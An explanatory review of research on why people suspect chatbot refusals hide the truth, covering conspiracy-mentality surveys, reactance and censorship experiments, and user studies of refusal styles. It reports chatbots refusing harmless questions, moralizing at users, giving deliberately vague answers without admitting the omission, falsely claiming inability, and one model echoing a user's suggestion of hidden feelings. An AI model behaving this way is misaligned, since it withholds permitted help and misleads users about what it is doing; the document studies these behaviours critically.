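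Hauschild and colleagues also found that mistrustful people reported more difficulty understanding their own and other people's thoughts and feelings, and that this difficulty was associated with higher conspiracy mentality. That could matter when users have to guess why a chatbot refused. The survey can't establish cause and effect. Believing in plots might make people mistrustful, or a third factor might produce both.

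Mistrust was much more weakly correlated with belief in particular conspiracy theories than conspiracy mentality was. Tanzer and colleagues asked about several kinds of COVID-19 conspiracy belief, including theories about the cause of the virus and the reasons for lockdown. After allowing for age, sex, income, education and analytical thinking, the correlations with these beliefs were between 0.09 and 0.19 for mistrust and between 0.39 and 0.52 for conspiracy mentality. Some of that gap is to be expected, because a person who agrees with general statements about conspiracies will naturally agree with more specific ones.

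Tanzer and colleagues showed participants 20 politically neutral headlines, some real and some fake. People high in mistrust were no better than others at telling them apart, and in a second study, with 502 people, they were slightly more likely to think the fake ones were accurate. So if mistrustful users do doubt chatbots more, there is no reason to expect them to doubt false answers in particular.

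### Conspiracy mentality and attitudes to AI

In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) asked 298 Americans for their views on AI and measured their conspiracy mentality, using Bruder's five statements, and eight other personality traits. People higher in conspiracy mentality tended to view AI more negatively, with a correlation of −0.22. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 43% of people with above-average conspiracy mentality would have an above-average opinion of AI, against 57% of the rest.

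Conspiracy mentality was still linked to attitudes towards AI after Stein and colleagues took account of age, gender and the other traits. It explained a further 4% of the variation in attitudes, and everything they measured explained 14% in total. Agreeableness was the only other personality trait that clearly mattered, and more agreeable people viewed AI more positively. Stein and colleagues suggest that trust explains both results. Most people don't understand how an AI system works, so their opinion of it may depend on whether they trust the people behind it.

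That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. Stein and colleagues deliberately asked about AI as a general set of abilities rather than about any product or company. Someone might dislike AI because they expect to lose their job to it or think it makes things up, without suspecting OpenAI of hiding anything. The result also rests on one group of paid online participants, about two thirds of them men. Stein and colleagues point out that negative attitudes to AI may be justified.

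They did not measure epistemic mistrust. If it affected attitudes to AI only through conspiracy mentality, the British and American figures together would imply a correlation of about −0.07 (0.30 times −0.22), which is too small to matter much. Mistrust could also have an effect of its own, but researchers would have to measure both traits in the same people to find out.

### Beliefs about plots involving AI

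Disliking AI is only indirect evidence of suspicion. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) asked people directly whether they believed in plots involving AI. Five of the ten survey statements described people misusing AI, such as governments and corporations using it to monitor individuals constantly. The other five described plots by AI itself, such as collecting information to control humanity. People who agreed with one set usually agreed with the other (a correlation of 0.78), so Zhao and colleagues treated them as one belief.

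In their survey of 300 Americans, this belief was stronger among people who thought AI could operate without human help (a correlation of 0.32) and weaker among those who thought AI's interests match those of humans (−0.19). It had no relation to whether people found AI transparent. The transparency questions concerned things like whether ordinary people can easily understand AI's decisions. A company can be open about its rules even if nobody can follow how its model works, so this result need not discourage companies from publishing them.

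Zhao and colleagues then tested in experiments whether these perceptions cause the suspicion. They told 400 Americans about ShopWise, an imaginary AI that recommends products in a shopping app. They randomly assigned some to read that it needed instructions from its users and others to read that it did not. Some read that it was designed to serve its users' interests and others that it served its developers'. A second experiment with 400 people used ChatBanker, an imaginary chatbot in a banking app, described as serving either its users or the bank. A third used the shopping app again, with 400 Americans and 397 people in China. The table shows the average belief in a conspiracy involving the app, on a scale from 1 to 7.

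| Experiment | Needs input from users | Acts without it | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, US | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Banking chatbot, US | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Shopping app, US and China | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Telling people that the AI served the company raised their suspicion by half to three quarters of a point each time. Because participants were randomly assigned a description, the descriptions must have caused the difference. In the first experiment, though, people who read that ShopWise served its developers also thought it more autonomous, so the effect of whom it served is hard to separate from the effect of its perceived autonomy. The banking experiment did not have this problem and gave similar results.

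These experiments suggest a connection between two of the readings described at the start. A user who sees a refusal as the company protecting itself already believes that the chatbot serves the company first. Zhao and colleagues found that this belief makes people more likely to suspect a plot, so the self-protection reading could lead to the concealment reading. However, participants didn't see any refusals. They read a description that stated whose interests the app served, and the plots they considered were about control and the misuse of personal information, not about withholding the truth.

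Zhao and colleagues also did not measure conspiracy mentality, so they could not tell whether the descriptions affected everyone or mainly people who already tended to suspect plots.

In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) compared beliefs about AI with a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. They developed the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale, which has 30 statements on subjects such as global control, disinformation and the arms race, and gave it to 788 adults in Turkey. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.51 with scores on a short questionnaire about conspiracy beliefs in general, which includes the claim that somebody is concealing evidence of contact with aliens.

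This is more than twice the correlation that Stein and colleagues found, but the two are hard to compare. Stein and colleagues measured how much people like AI, whereas both Turkish questionnaires measure agreement with alarming claims.

The scale also probably measures more than belief in conspiracies. One of the original statements is that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually be able to rule humans. That could happen without a secret plot, and AI developers themselves worry about losing control of their systems. Scores on the scale correlated more strongly with anxiety about AI replacing workers (0.65) than with general conspiracy belief. People with a university degree also scored higher than those who had only finished high school. A high score may often reflect worry about where AI is heading rather than a belief that a company is lying about it.

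### How common the suspicion is

Americans in Zhao and colleagues' survey averaged 3.2 out of 7 for belief in AI plots, on the disagreeing side of the midpoint, while Lin and colleagues' Turkish participants averaged about 3.7 out of 5, on the agreeing side. These averages don't show that Turks are more suspicious of AI than Americans, because the surveys used different statements and the Turkish sample was mostly young people (average age 25) who had followed a link on social media. But Turkish speakers also gave the highest average answers to four of Bruder's five statements, so some of the difference may be real.

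Zhao and colleagues' third experiment allows a fairer comparison because people in both countries answered the same questions. Americans were more inclined than Chinese participants to believe in a plot, which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to greater concern about privacy. Some Chinese participants may also have been reluctant to agree, in an online survey, that a government uses an app to control society. Whose interests the app served explained about 14% of the variation in belief in China and about 1% in the United States.

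Survey results also depend on who chooses to take part. The German speakers in Bruder and colleagues' study averaged 5.9 out of 10 across the five statements, while Hauschild and colleagues' German panel averaged 5.2. Bruder's volunteers were recruited through forums and social networks for a study of conspiracy theories, and the invitation probably attracted people interested in the subject. The nine years between the two studies could also explain some of the difference.

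An average does not show how many people hold a belief. Tanzer and colleagues cite a survey of a representative British sample in which about half endorsed conspiracy thinking about COVID-19 to some degree, but only about 10% very strongly. Opinion about AI companies may well be similar, with a small group who are convinced and a much larger one who have some doubts. If so, a question that allowed only yes or no would be misleading.

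The studies of AI described here do not compare people by political party. Stein and colleagues had a politically balanced sample but left politics out of their analysis, and Zhao and colleagues recorded it only as a control variable. None of the trait questionnaires or AI scales includes a question about whether technology companies suppress political views, so they cannot show how many people think so or whether Republicans and Democrats differ.

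In a 2025 Stanford report, which *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) cites, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied perceived political slant in chatbots by having users evaluate the models. People can perceive slant without suspecting concealment, for instance if they think a chatbot leans left because of the text it learned from. Conversely, a chatbot that refuses every political question would show no slant in its answers, but it might still make users suspect that something is being hidden.

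People's trust in AI companies is also separate from their views on what chatbots should refuse. A person who believes a chatbot is hiding the truth about vaccines may still want it to turn down a request for a nerve-agent recipe, and someone who trusts the company completely may think adults should be able to ask for anything. Researchers who asked only about trust in AI would misclassify the first person as an opponent of safety filtering and the second as a supporter.

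## What experiments on censorship show about belief

To test whether withholding information makes people more suspicious, researchers have to withhold it from a randomly chosen group and compare that group with the other participants. Surveys can't show this because they can only identify people who are already suspicious. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1970s, using speeches, government documents and news headlines. None of the experiments involved a chatbot, so applying their results to AI refusals is an inference.

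Withholding information could change what people believe in two ways. They may resent the restriction and want the information more, or they may take the restriction as a clue about what is being withheld. People who read an AI refusal as concealment are taking it as a clue, but much of the research is about resentment.

### How reactance works

Psychologists call the resentful response reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels they have lost or are about to lose. Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) reviews how it has developed.

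Reactance starts with a freedom to do, feel or think something. People can only lose a freedom that they know about and believe they can use. Someone who has asked a chatbot about medicines every day for a year probably feels free to do so. Few people feel free to get a nerve-agent recipe from a chatbot, so refusing to provide it should cause little reactance.

The next step is a threat, meaning anything that makes the freedom harder to use. The more the freedom matters to someone, the stronger their reaction should be.

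Reactance combines anger with negative thoughts, such as arguments against the message. Brehm believed nobody could measure it directly, and for decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. This made it easy to blame reactance whenever a message failed to persuade. In 2005, Dillard and Shen tested a direct measure in experiments on flossing and student drinking. Participants rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them. They also wrote down their thoughts, which assistants sorted into supportive, neutral and negative. The anger and negative thoughts were so closely linked that researchers now usually treat them as one reaction.

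Finally, people try to restore the freedom. They can do this directly by doing the forbidden thing, as when a student reads a leaflet against drinking and then has a drink. They may also come to like the forbidden option more, criticize whoever threatened it, deny that there was a problem, or use a related freedom instead. A user who gets a refusal could ask another chatbot, decide that the answer must be worth having, or think less of the company. None of these reactions requires them to believe that the withheld answer is true. Reactance could make someone eager to know how many vaccine deaths people have reported without giving them any idea of the number.

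### How strong the reaction is

Most measurements of reactance come from health campaigns. Li and Shi (2026), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined the results of 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Messages in forceful, controlling language produced more reactance than milder ones. The correlation was 0.20 for reactance overall, 0.21 for anger alone and 0.17 for negative thoughts alone. Stressing the benefits of following the advice rather than the risks of ignoring it made no significant difference.

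A correlation of 0.20 is modest and means the wording accounted for about 4% of the variation in reactance. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the forceful version would show more reactance than a random reader of the mild version about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

The effect on persuasion is probably even smaller. Angrier people were less persuaded, with a correlation of −0.23. If forceful wording reduced persuasion only by making people angry, its correlation with persuasion would be about −0.05 (0.21 times −0.23).

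Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached broadly similar conclusions in *Words that trigger*, which covered 35 studies with 10,658 participants. Forceful language made people feel that a message threatened their freedom, and people who felt this also tended to get angry and argue against the message. But Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that the link between reactance and failure to persuade was relatively weak. Results also varied widely between studies, and adding more commands or exclamation points to a message did not reliably strengthen the reaction.

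People can also show reactance without coming to believe the opposite of what they are told. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, studied messages about scientists' agreement on climate change. They concluded that the messages may provoke reactance in conservatives, but found no evidence across the combined experiments that the messages backfire.

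These figures are only a loose guide to refusals. A bossy leaflet about drinking leaves the reader free to drink, but a refusal withholds the answer, so it could provoke a stronger reaction. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, a summary of Li and Shi's work, adds that reactance was greater for text than for richer formats such as video, and when messages targeted habits. Chatbots mostly use text, and many people use them habitually. But a user can often get the same answer elsewhere within a minute, which should weaken the reaction.

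### When a censor persuades people of what it forbids

Experiments on censorship resemble a refusal more closely because they withhold something completely. In one of the first, in 1971, Ashmore and colleagues told students that the dean had censored a speech they were going to hear. The students moved towards the speech's position, whether or not they had agreed with it beforehand. According to reactance theory, the dean had threatened their freedom to hold that opinion, and they restored that freedom by moving closer to the opinion.

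According to balance theory, a rival explanation, people prefer to agree with those they like and disagree with those they don't. If the students disliked the dean, they might have moved towards the speech to get away from his opinion. When people like the censor, balance theory predicts that they will side with the censor, while reactance theory predicts that they will still move towards the speech.

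*The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) tested this on 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina who came to hear a taped speech. Some expected the speaker to argue that police should never be allowed on campus, which most students disagreed with. Others expected an argument that mixed dormitories benefit university life, which most agreed with. The experimenter then announced that an outside group had objected and that he couldn't play the tape.

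Some students heard that the censor was the campus YM-YWCA, a Christian association that students generally liked, and others heard that it was the John Birch Society, a far-right group that they generally disliked. Half the students also heard that the group had just finished a two-year study of the subject, a detail meant to make it seem expert. Afterwards a second experimenter, who didn't know what the students had heard about the censor, asked for their opinions in what looked like a separate survey.

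In seven of the eight combinations, censorship made students want to hear the tape more and moved their opinions towards it, even though they hadn't heard any of it. On a scale from 1 (agree) to 21 (disagree), students who expected to hear the speech against campus police averaged 16.4. Those who learned that the John Birch Society had blocked it averaged about 11, the middle of the scale. When the YM-YWCA blocked it without claiming expertise, the average was 12.4.

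The exception came when the YM-YWCA, presented as an expert, blocked the speech on police. Students in that group wanted to hear the tape less than students who had met no censorship. Their average opinion, 17.5, was also slightly further from the speech's position, though that small difference could be chance. The YM-YWCA's expertise had no such effect when it blocked the speech on dormitories, which students already agreed with. So a censor avoided a backlash only when students liked it, thought it knew the subject and already doubted what it was censoring.

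Students also liked the YM-YWCA less when it censored a speech. Its average rating worsened from 3.3 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 (like) to 10 (dislike), except when it was presented as an expert blocking the speech on police. The John Birch Society lost no goodwill, perhaps because students already disliked it or expected it to censor. If AI companies are like the YM-YWCA, refusals will do the most damage to the companies that people already think well of.

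The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, including the shift of five points on a 21-point scale. Each condition had only six small groups of students, all from one campus. The censorship was also obvious to the students, who gave their opinions soon afterwards.

Worchel and colleagues also suggested that censors gain nothing by justifying themselves, which seems too strong. They based this on the finding that students in the exceptional condition thought no better of the YM-YWCA's reason for its decision than other students did. But they never varied the justification on its own, as later tests of explanations for removing posts have done.

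In one version of an earlier experiment by Worchel and Arnold, from 1973, the experimenter announced that he would overrule the censor and play the tape. Once students knew they could hear the speech, they followed the judgment of a censor they liked, wanting to hear it less and agreeing with it less. A disliked censor had the opposite effect. A warning from a trusted company might work the same way, as long as the user can still get the answer.

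### Black boxes that hid nothing

The students in these experiments knew what the speaker would have argued, but people who suspect a cover-up usually have to guess at what they aren't seeing, as readers of a redacted document do. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues expected such readers to reason that a government that blacks something out must have something to hide.

They tested this with the crash of TWA Flight 800, which exploded after leaving New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapor in a tank had ignited. According to a persistent conspiracy theory, the US Navy accidentally shot the plane down and the government covered it up.

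In 2014, Nyhan and colleagues recruited 2,524 Americans online and gave them all a short, balanced account of the dispute. One group then read three official documents supporting the investigators' conclusion. A second group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so the documents looked redacted but had no words missing. A control group read old recipes. Everyone then rated how likely five statements about the crash were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 6, where higher scores meant more belief in a conspiracy.

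In 2015 the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,515 new participants. This time, people who got the redacted version also read that the government had removed details to protect aviation safety and national security.

| What people read | Average belief, 2014 | Believers, 2014 | Average belief, 2015 | Believers, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Documents without redactions | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |
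| Documents with redactions | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |

(Believers are people whose average answer was above the midpoint of the scale.)

In both experiments, adding black boxes that hid nothing to documents increased belief in the conspiracy. The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment. The share of believers was six percentage points higher with the boxes than without them in 2014, and four points higher in 2015.

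Redacting the documents cancelled roughly 70% of the reassurance that the full versions gave in 2014 and half of it in 2015, but the redacted documents never made people more suspicious than the recipes did. The stated reason for the redactions may not explain the smaller loss in 2015, because the two experiments used different participants a year apart.

The closest parallel in chatbots is partial compliance, in which the model answers but openly leaves something out. If the result carries over, such an answer would reassure people less than a complete one but wouldn't leave them more suspicious than no answer. A flat refusal offers no information to offset the suspicion, and Nyhan and colleagues didn't test an equivalent, such as a fully redacted document.

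The researchers had also expected the redactions to have more effect on people predisposed to conspiracy theories, whom they identified using two statements, including one that a small and secretive group decides much of what happens in the world. These people believed more in a Flight 800 conspiracy regardless of what they read. The redactions had about half as much effect on them as on everyone else in 2014 and nearly three times as much in 2015, but either difference could easily have been due to chance.

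That counts against the idea that refusals mainly provoke people who already tend to believe in conspiracies. But two statements measure conspiracy mentality only crudely, and the experiments could have missed a modest difference.

### What people think censorship means

When the subject is COVID-19, which is partisan in a way Flight 800 isn't, Americans' politics seem to affect what they infer from censorship. *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes three studies of this by Victoria Parker and colleagues.

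The first experiment had 1,000 participants, balanced between liberals and conservatives. They read three headlines about the possible laboratory origin of the virus, alternative treatments and the risks of vaccines. Some saw neutral versions, while others saw versions claiming that "the truth" was being kept from them. Liberals found the headlines that claimed censorship less attractive and less believable than the neutral ones. Conservatives found the headlines more attractive and believable than liberals did, but they rated both versions about the same. The claim of censorship therefore widened the political gap because it put liberals off.

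In a second study, 390 people said what censorship of these topics would mean. Liberals tended to assume that the information was harmful or false, while conservatives tended to assume that powerful people were suppressing something valuable. The Bayesian account of refusals would predict this difference if the two groups started with different opinions of the censor.

In the third study, 973 people read an invented article about vaccine risks. Its figures showed that vaccination did not increase the risk of severe symptoms, but readers had to compare proportions to see this. Conservatives who saw a headline presenting the information as censored were more likely to conclude, wrongly, that vaccination increased the risk. Conservatives who saw a neutral headline mostly read the figures correctly, as did liberals, whichever headline they saw. So a claim of censorship may mislead people by making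 them check the evidence less carefully.

The liberals' reaction resembles the exception in the 1975 experiment rather than its usual result, in which censorship drew people towards a speech they disagreed with. Liberals probably doubted these COVID-19 claims already, and many would have assumed that the censors were following medical experts they trusted.

All the headlines made claims that conservatives were more likely to favor, so the studies can't show that conservatives are generally quicker to suspect suppression. Perhaps anyone suspects it when the censored claim suits their side. A fair test would include claims that appeal to liberals, such as the one about the 2020 election that the America.gov chatbot stopped making.

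### Objecting to a removal without believing the content

People can also object to censorship of something they know is false. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) showed this in a national survey of 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. Each participant saw two false headlines, one favorable to each party, and read that independent fact-checkers had established that both were false.

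| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

(The last row leaves out people who answered "don't know".)

Some participants didn't accept the fact-checkers' verdict and rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. But the gap between the parties hardly changed when Appel and colleagues looked only at people who agreed that a headline was inaccurate. Democrats in this group were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed and about half as likely to call its removal censorship.

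Appel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to values. Republicans may value free expression more, or they may have adopted the argument of politicians who present moderation as a free speech issue. Bias toward one's own party played a smaller part. Democrats were 11 percentage points less likely to want a false headline removed if it favored their own party, partly because they were more likely to believe it. Republicans showed no such difference.

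Someone who calls a chatbot's refusal censorship may think the withheld claim is nonsense and still believe that a company has no right to withhold it. Proving the claim false wouldn't satisfy that person. Researchers who counted every such complaint as a belief that the chatbot is hiding the truth would overestimate how many people believe this.

Other people's complaints can also influence how fair a removal seems. In *Who Can Say What?*, Weber, Gonçalves and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,586 people in three countries on how they judge content moderation when the affected user publicly denounces it, for instance as a limit on free speech or as political targeting. The experiment measured how fair participants found the moderation, not whether they thought the removed post was true. Many people probably also hear of a chatbot's refusal from someone who is already angry about it.

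### Why censorship often works anyway

Censorship would be of little use to governments if it reliably made people want what it hides. Research on China suggests that it often works without much backlash.

The political scientist Margaret Roberts, who also worked on the headline study, argues in her 2018 book *Censored* that Chinese internet censorship relies heavily on friction, meaning that the authorities make information slower, more expensive or more awkward to get, but not impossible. Someone determined can get round the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes internet traffic through another country. Most people don't bother, and many don't notice that anything is missing.

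In a field experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested how much people want censored information. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. When Chen and Yang temporarily encouraged some of them to read foreign news, those students kept reading it afterward, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially. Censorship had worked partly because the students hadn't known the value of the information it kept from them.

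Sudden censorship can instead lead people to more of what the government censors. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts reported in 2018 that the block led millions of people to get VPNs, which also gave them access to sites China had blocked for years. Many joined Twitter and Facebook. People who had shown little interest in politics began reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia and following Chinese activists.

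Reactance theory is consistent with both results, because it holds that people react only to losing a freedom they know they have. Instagram's users lost something they used every day, noticed immediately and had a way to get it back. The students in Beijing had grown up without foreign news sites and had no habit of reading them. The laboratory experiments resemble the Instagram case, since participants knew exactly what they were losing and often who had taken it away.

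The experiments mostly measure what people believe or want, whereas the studies of China also track what they do. A person can want a tape slightly more and still make no effort to find it. Censorship can therefore keep information from most people while increasing suspicion among those who notice it. In the first Flight 800 experiment, the black redaction boxes raised the share of believers by six percentage points. Among 1,000 similar readers, that would add 60 believers if everyone saw the boxes, but only 6 if one in ten did.

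An explicit refusal is closer to the Instagram block than to friction. The user wants the answer, can see that it was refused, and may be able to switch easily to another chatbot. The reaction should be strongest when a company suddenly restricts something that people are used to asking about, and weaker for requests that chatbots have always refused.

Silent omission and filtered training data work more like friction, because users seldom notice them. Developers therefore have an incentive to use the least honest restrictions, since those are the least likely to provoke suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic give up that advantage by having rules against hidden omissions, but their users at least know when a model is withholding something and don't have to discover it later from somebody else.

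## How people react when a chatbot refuses

Since at least 2024, researchers have run experiments in which people read chatbot refusals, so the evidence isn't limited to inferences from censored speeches and redacted documents. But these experiments mostly measure how satisfied or frustrated people are, and none appears to have measured whether a safety refusal makes people more likely to believe the withheld claim.

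### Flat refusals, explanations and vague answers

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about things a chatbot can't do and the other about things its rules forbid. The styles were a brief refusal with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. People found the brief refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the others, and they generally liked the diverting ones.

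Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran an experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant put eight questions to chatbots, and the researchers supplied a motive for each one. Someone who asked how vaccines work, for example, had to imagine being either a medical student or a speechwriter who planned to claim falsely that vaccines don't work. Four of the eight questions got a full answer, and the other four each got a different kind of response:

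- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal that gave a reason
- a redirection, which declined the request but offered related information
- partial compliance, which gave general information but nothing specific enough to act on

Participants then rated the response on ten seven-point scales. These covered whether the chatbot had complied, whether it should have, how well the response matched expectations, and how helpful, ethically appropriate and transparent it was. Participants also rated how satisfied, frustrated and disturbed they felt and whether they would use the chatbot again. The table shows how much each kind of response changed four of these ratings compared with a full answer.

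| Response | Satisfaction | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.77 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.94 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

People preferred a full answer to any kind of refusal. Among the refusals, partial compliance did best on every measure. It lowered satisfaction and raised frustration less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent but only somewhat less annoying.

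To produce the partial compliance responses, Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to seem cooperative while being deliberately vague, without ever saying that it was holding something back. That is closer to silent omission than to the open partial compliance described at the start, and Anthropic's rules would count it as a fault. Participants still rated these answers as about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything was missing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would react to a model that openly left something out, or how they would feel on discovering that it had done so secretly.

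People do seem to care whether they deserved a refusal, although the motive participants were asked to imagine barely changed their ratings on average. The kind of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found it, while the motive explained less than 0.1%. But the motive's effect depended on the response. Adding up the coefficients in Zheng and colleagues' more detailed analysis shows that a harmful motive made a full answer seem about 0.3 points less appropriate and a flat refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the same analysis that participants who imagined harmful motives took refusals worse, but the sums for flat refusals show that those who imagined harmless motives were about 0.7 points less satisfied.

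All 20 questions in the experiment looked harmless, including one about the benefits of a balanced diet. Most people would probably find it unreasonable for a chatbot to refuse to answer them, so the figures may exaggerate how much people mind when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. The participants were also playing a role and had nothing at stake in the answer.

Zheng and colleagues also tested nine models available in 2025, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the models used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. One likely reason is that they were trained to produce answers that score well with a reward model (a program that scores possible answers). Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and used GPT-4o as a sixth. Partial compliance often scored lowest of all the refusals, while several of the six gave flat refusals the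 top score when the user had a harmful motive. Scores also varied between the six, and two of them scored full compliance highest even for questions that looked harmful.

Training on these scores could teach a model to refuse in the way users like least. But a low score for the vague answers isn't clearly a mistake, since people may have liked those answers only because they didn't notice what was left out.

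### How wording conveys blame or secrecy

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests each and sorted the refusals by the reason given. The model called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong in 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited its rules in 6% and claimed to be unable to help in 1%.

Each reason a chatbot gives for refusing places responsibility on a different party. A claim of inability places it on the model, an appeal to the rules places it on the company, and an ethical objection places it on the user, who may have had a good reason to ask.

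The reason a model gives for refusing may also affect which of the three readings a user adopts, though the researchers studied only what models wrote, not how users reacted. An ethical objection mentions a harm, which supports the reading that the refusal is meant to prevent one. A reference to company policy identifies who made the decision but not why, so a user could easily conclude that the company is protecting itself. When the model gives no reason, people have to rely on what they already think of the company. A false claim of inability is probably the most damaging, because a user who knows the model can answer will recognize the claim as untrue.

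Users of different chatbots see different kinds of refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model from Anthropic, raised an ethical objection in 92% of its own.

The tone of refusals has also changed. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, found that chatbot refusals tended to open with an apology and then moralize, telling users what is "important" and "not appropriate". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 0% to 4% for models released two years later. Refusals still included moral judgments, and none of the 16 models softened them by hedging, as people often do.

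A scolding tone could well provoke reactance, though research on health campaigns suggests the effect would be modest. Moralizing can also do other harm. Even when users asked about suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. Expressing concern can also sound like an accusation. When a user asked how to injure someone with a knife, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined and encouraged them to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others.

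All 200 requests were harmful, so these figures don't show how models respond when they wrongly treat a harmless question as harmful. In 39% of the refusals, the model also provided safer information or guidance, which is the goal of newer training methods known as safe completion.

### What users say about refusals

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals in conversations about mental health. The researchers surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

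Refusals made some of these users feel accused or watched. One said she felt shame when a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate. Another had remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it, since it no longer seemed "on your side". A third thought flat refusals sounded "corporate" because they were so unlike the rest of the conversation.

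One long-time user preferred flat refusals to redirections, unlike most participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. She said redirections can feel gentler to newcomers, but she had learned to recognize their stock phrases and thought the redirections were "camouflaged". With a flat refusal, she at least knew that something she said had set off a safeguard. One person's opinion can't overturn an experiment with 480 people, but those people saw each kind of refusal only once, and vague answers may become less appealing as users learn to spot them.

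Users' reactions also depend on what they expected. A man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend was furious when it wouldn't discuss something, because friends are "supposed to talk to me about everything". This fits reactance theory, since he had believed he was free to raise any subject. He later decided, though, that ChatGPT was right to tell him to seek help. Another user, who had felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot refused to help in an online argument, came to see it as a machine trying to be safe.

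The survey shows a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), participants rated examples of refusals 3.5 on average for their short-term psychological effect and 4.1 for their long-term effect. So people who fill in a questionnaire immediately after a refusal may be at their angriest. However, the sample was small and self-selected, and Tang and colleagues took most of the examples from online reports, which tend to describe bad experiences.

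In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) analyzed 254 comments on 41 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Some users complained that Sora had blocked innocent videos without explanation, that it refused things it had allowed the day before, and that they had no way to appeal. Shen and colleagues conclude that many users accept moderation but object to how opaque it is. Some commenters wanted stricter limits and told others to stop using celebrities' faces without consent.

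Complaints like these are about legitimacy, meaning whether the company has the right to set a restriction and used a fair process. Neither study quotes a user who thought a refusal was hiding the truth. This is only weak evidence that the belief is rare, because people don't usually use a video generator or a chatbot companion to settle factual disputes. The complaints do show that people can find a refusal insulting, arbitrary or even sinister without concluding anything about the truth of what they asked.

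### The belief that training hides a real self

Some people believe that training hides a chatbot's real self, especially when the chatbot denies having feelings or being conscious. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *ChatGPT Just Suddenly Broke Free From Its Training...?*, expresses this belief. The writer asked ChatGPT about emotions, and it gave the usual answer that it had only simulations based on its training data. The writer kept pressing, eventually asking whether there wasn't "even a subtle uncertainty" behind the denial. ChatGPT then said that subtle uncertainty "has always been there" and began to talk about its own complexity.

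The writer believes that training on human ratings gives a model strong habits, including denying inner experience. Training may also have suppressed competing signals, which the right question can bring out. The writer thought the new answers were more honest than the old ones and might be glimpses of "proto-consciousness".

Here people apply the concealment reading to the model itself. They take its denial as evidence that someone has suppressed the truth, and they think its later admission reveals that truth. As with the conspiracy theories discussed earlier, it is hard to see what answer could have counted against the belief.

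The conversation is poor evidence that ChatGPT has inner experience, because its admission repeated the words in the question. Language models often agree with what a user suggests, so ChatGPT might have given this answer whether or not it had any inner experience. If it was equally likely to do so in either case, the answer isn't evidence either way.

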